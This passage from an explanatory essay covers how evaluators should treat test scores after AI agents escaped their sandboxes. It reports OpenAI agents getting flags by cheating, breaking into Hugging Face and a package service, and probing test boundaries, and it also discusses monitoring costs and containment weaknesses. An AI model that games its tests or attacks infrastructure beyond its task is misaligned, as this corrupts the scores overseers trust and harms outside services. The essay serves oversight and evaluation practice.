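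### What becomes of earlier results

Repairing the apparatus does not correct the scores it has already produced. The investigator can keep, qualify or withdraw each result from the affected period, or rerun the test.

The choice depends partly on whether the doubtful runs could change the decision. The investigator first counts every doubtful success as a failure, which gives the lowest possible score, then counts every doubtful failure as a success, which gives the highest. A run with a missing or incomplete transcript counts as doubtful. With the limit for a wide release at 50%, the examples might look like this:

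| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Keep | The model solved 60 of 100 tasks on separate machines with their own credentials, and independent records match the score |
| Qualify | Eight of the 60 successes are doubtful. The score is between 52% and 60%, above the limit either way |
| Rerun | Fourteen of the 60 successes are doubtful. The score is between 46% and 60%, so it could fall on either side |
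| Withdraw | Most of the successes are doubtful, or nobody can tell which ones are, and a rerun is impossible |

OpenAI's July runs of *ExploitGym* are a real example of the last row. OpenAI says that most agents involved in the incident had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, in many cases days before they broke into Hugging Face. The scorer did not check how they had obtained it, so a score based on those flags would be almost no evidence of the model's skill at breaking into software. OpenAI has also locked the internal research model away, so it cannot simply repeat the runs. The only sound choice is to withdraw those results, although the transcripts are still useful evidence of how the agents behaved.

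The developer should give a qualified result's range, and the reason for that range, wherever it uses the score, including in comparisons with later models. Keeping the 60% figure in a table and explaining the problem only in a separate incident report would mislead most readers of the table.

Someone also has to trace the decisions that relied on a result. If a developer put a model on general release because of a false score of 48%, and the rerun gives 60%, the developer has to reconsider the release as well as the score.

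This problem is harder to fix if training has already rewarded cheating, as it did at OpenAI, because deleting the scores would not remove the effect on the model. That is a good reason to shut down models derived from it too, as OpenAI did on 25 July.

### Can the diagnostic ever be complete?

No diagnostic can find every flaw, and OpenAI's record strongly supports this objection. The company had tested and validated the sandbox that failed in July. It strengthened its environments over the summer, but a model still got out in September. In October, METR and Redwood Research published further weaknesses in its internal monitoring. If a developer had to prove that no escape route remained, it might never test again.

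A full examination covers the whole apparatus. The July repair covered one service, while the September attack exposed weaknesses in several parts of the system, and OpenAI could fix them before an agent in training used them. Even a full examination will miss some weaknesses, which is why there are stop rules and staged restarts.

In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR calls it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments, because agents will be much more capable in six months and will search hard for holes if they have the same motives. She is probably right about a diagnostic that examines only the boundary, but a diagnostic of the whole apparatus also removes impossible tasks, which gave many of the July agents a reason to look for holes. OpenAI is also now rewarding models in training for reporting a broken task or stopping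 safely. The boundary is still needed, but both measures should reduce the number of agents that probe it.

The objection about delay is at least as serious. A developer that stops safety tests knows less about what its model can do. The worst arrangement would be to pause the tests while training and internal use continue, because the model could become more dangerous without anyone measuring it. In September, OpenAI paused both training and testing of its most capable models. A release that depends on the missing result should wait too, or the delay will create pressure to skip the diagnostic.

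OpenAI has not published a total cost, but in August it wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to generate their output, so a test that needs $100,000 of computing for that output would need about $20,000 more for monitoring. OpenAI later said that it had gone ahead with the September pause despite losing ground to competitors. These accounts all come from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that its caution was expensive.

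A developer can reduce the burden by matching the checks to the risk of each test. A test in which a model answers written questions without tools may need only a record check and a known-answer test. If the model can run code, the tester should add the boundary checks. A break-in exercise with the safety filters off needs the whole procedure. OpenAI took a similar approach in August, when it resumed some workloads while others waited for stronger controls.

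Some tests can also run with more safeguards than the July ones had. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold when the agents ran with ChatGPT's production instructions and agent software. This setup would suit tests of how the released product behaves, but not tests of a model's maximum capability, because the safeguards might lower the score.

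Scaling the checks works only if the developer ranks the risks correctly, and a task's subject is a poor guide to its risk. The agents that attacked the package service and started its message board in May had tasks involving a spreadsheet and a protein database file. A ranking by subject would probably have put those tasks near the bottom.

OpenAI's monitoring requirement uses a better criterion. It covers all tests and all reinforcement learning in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has tools, whatever the task. Shared services also matter. If a spreadsheet exercise and a break-in exercise use the same package service, an agent in one can leave something there for an agent in the other, so both need the checks appropriate to the riskier exercise until the developer separates them.
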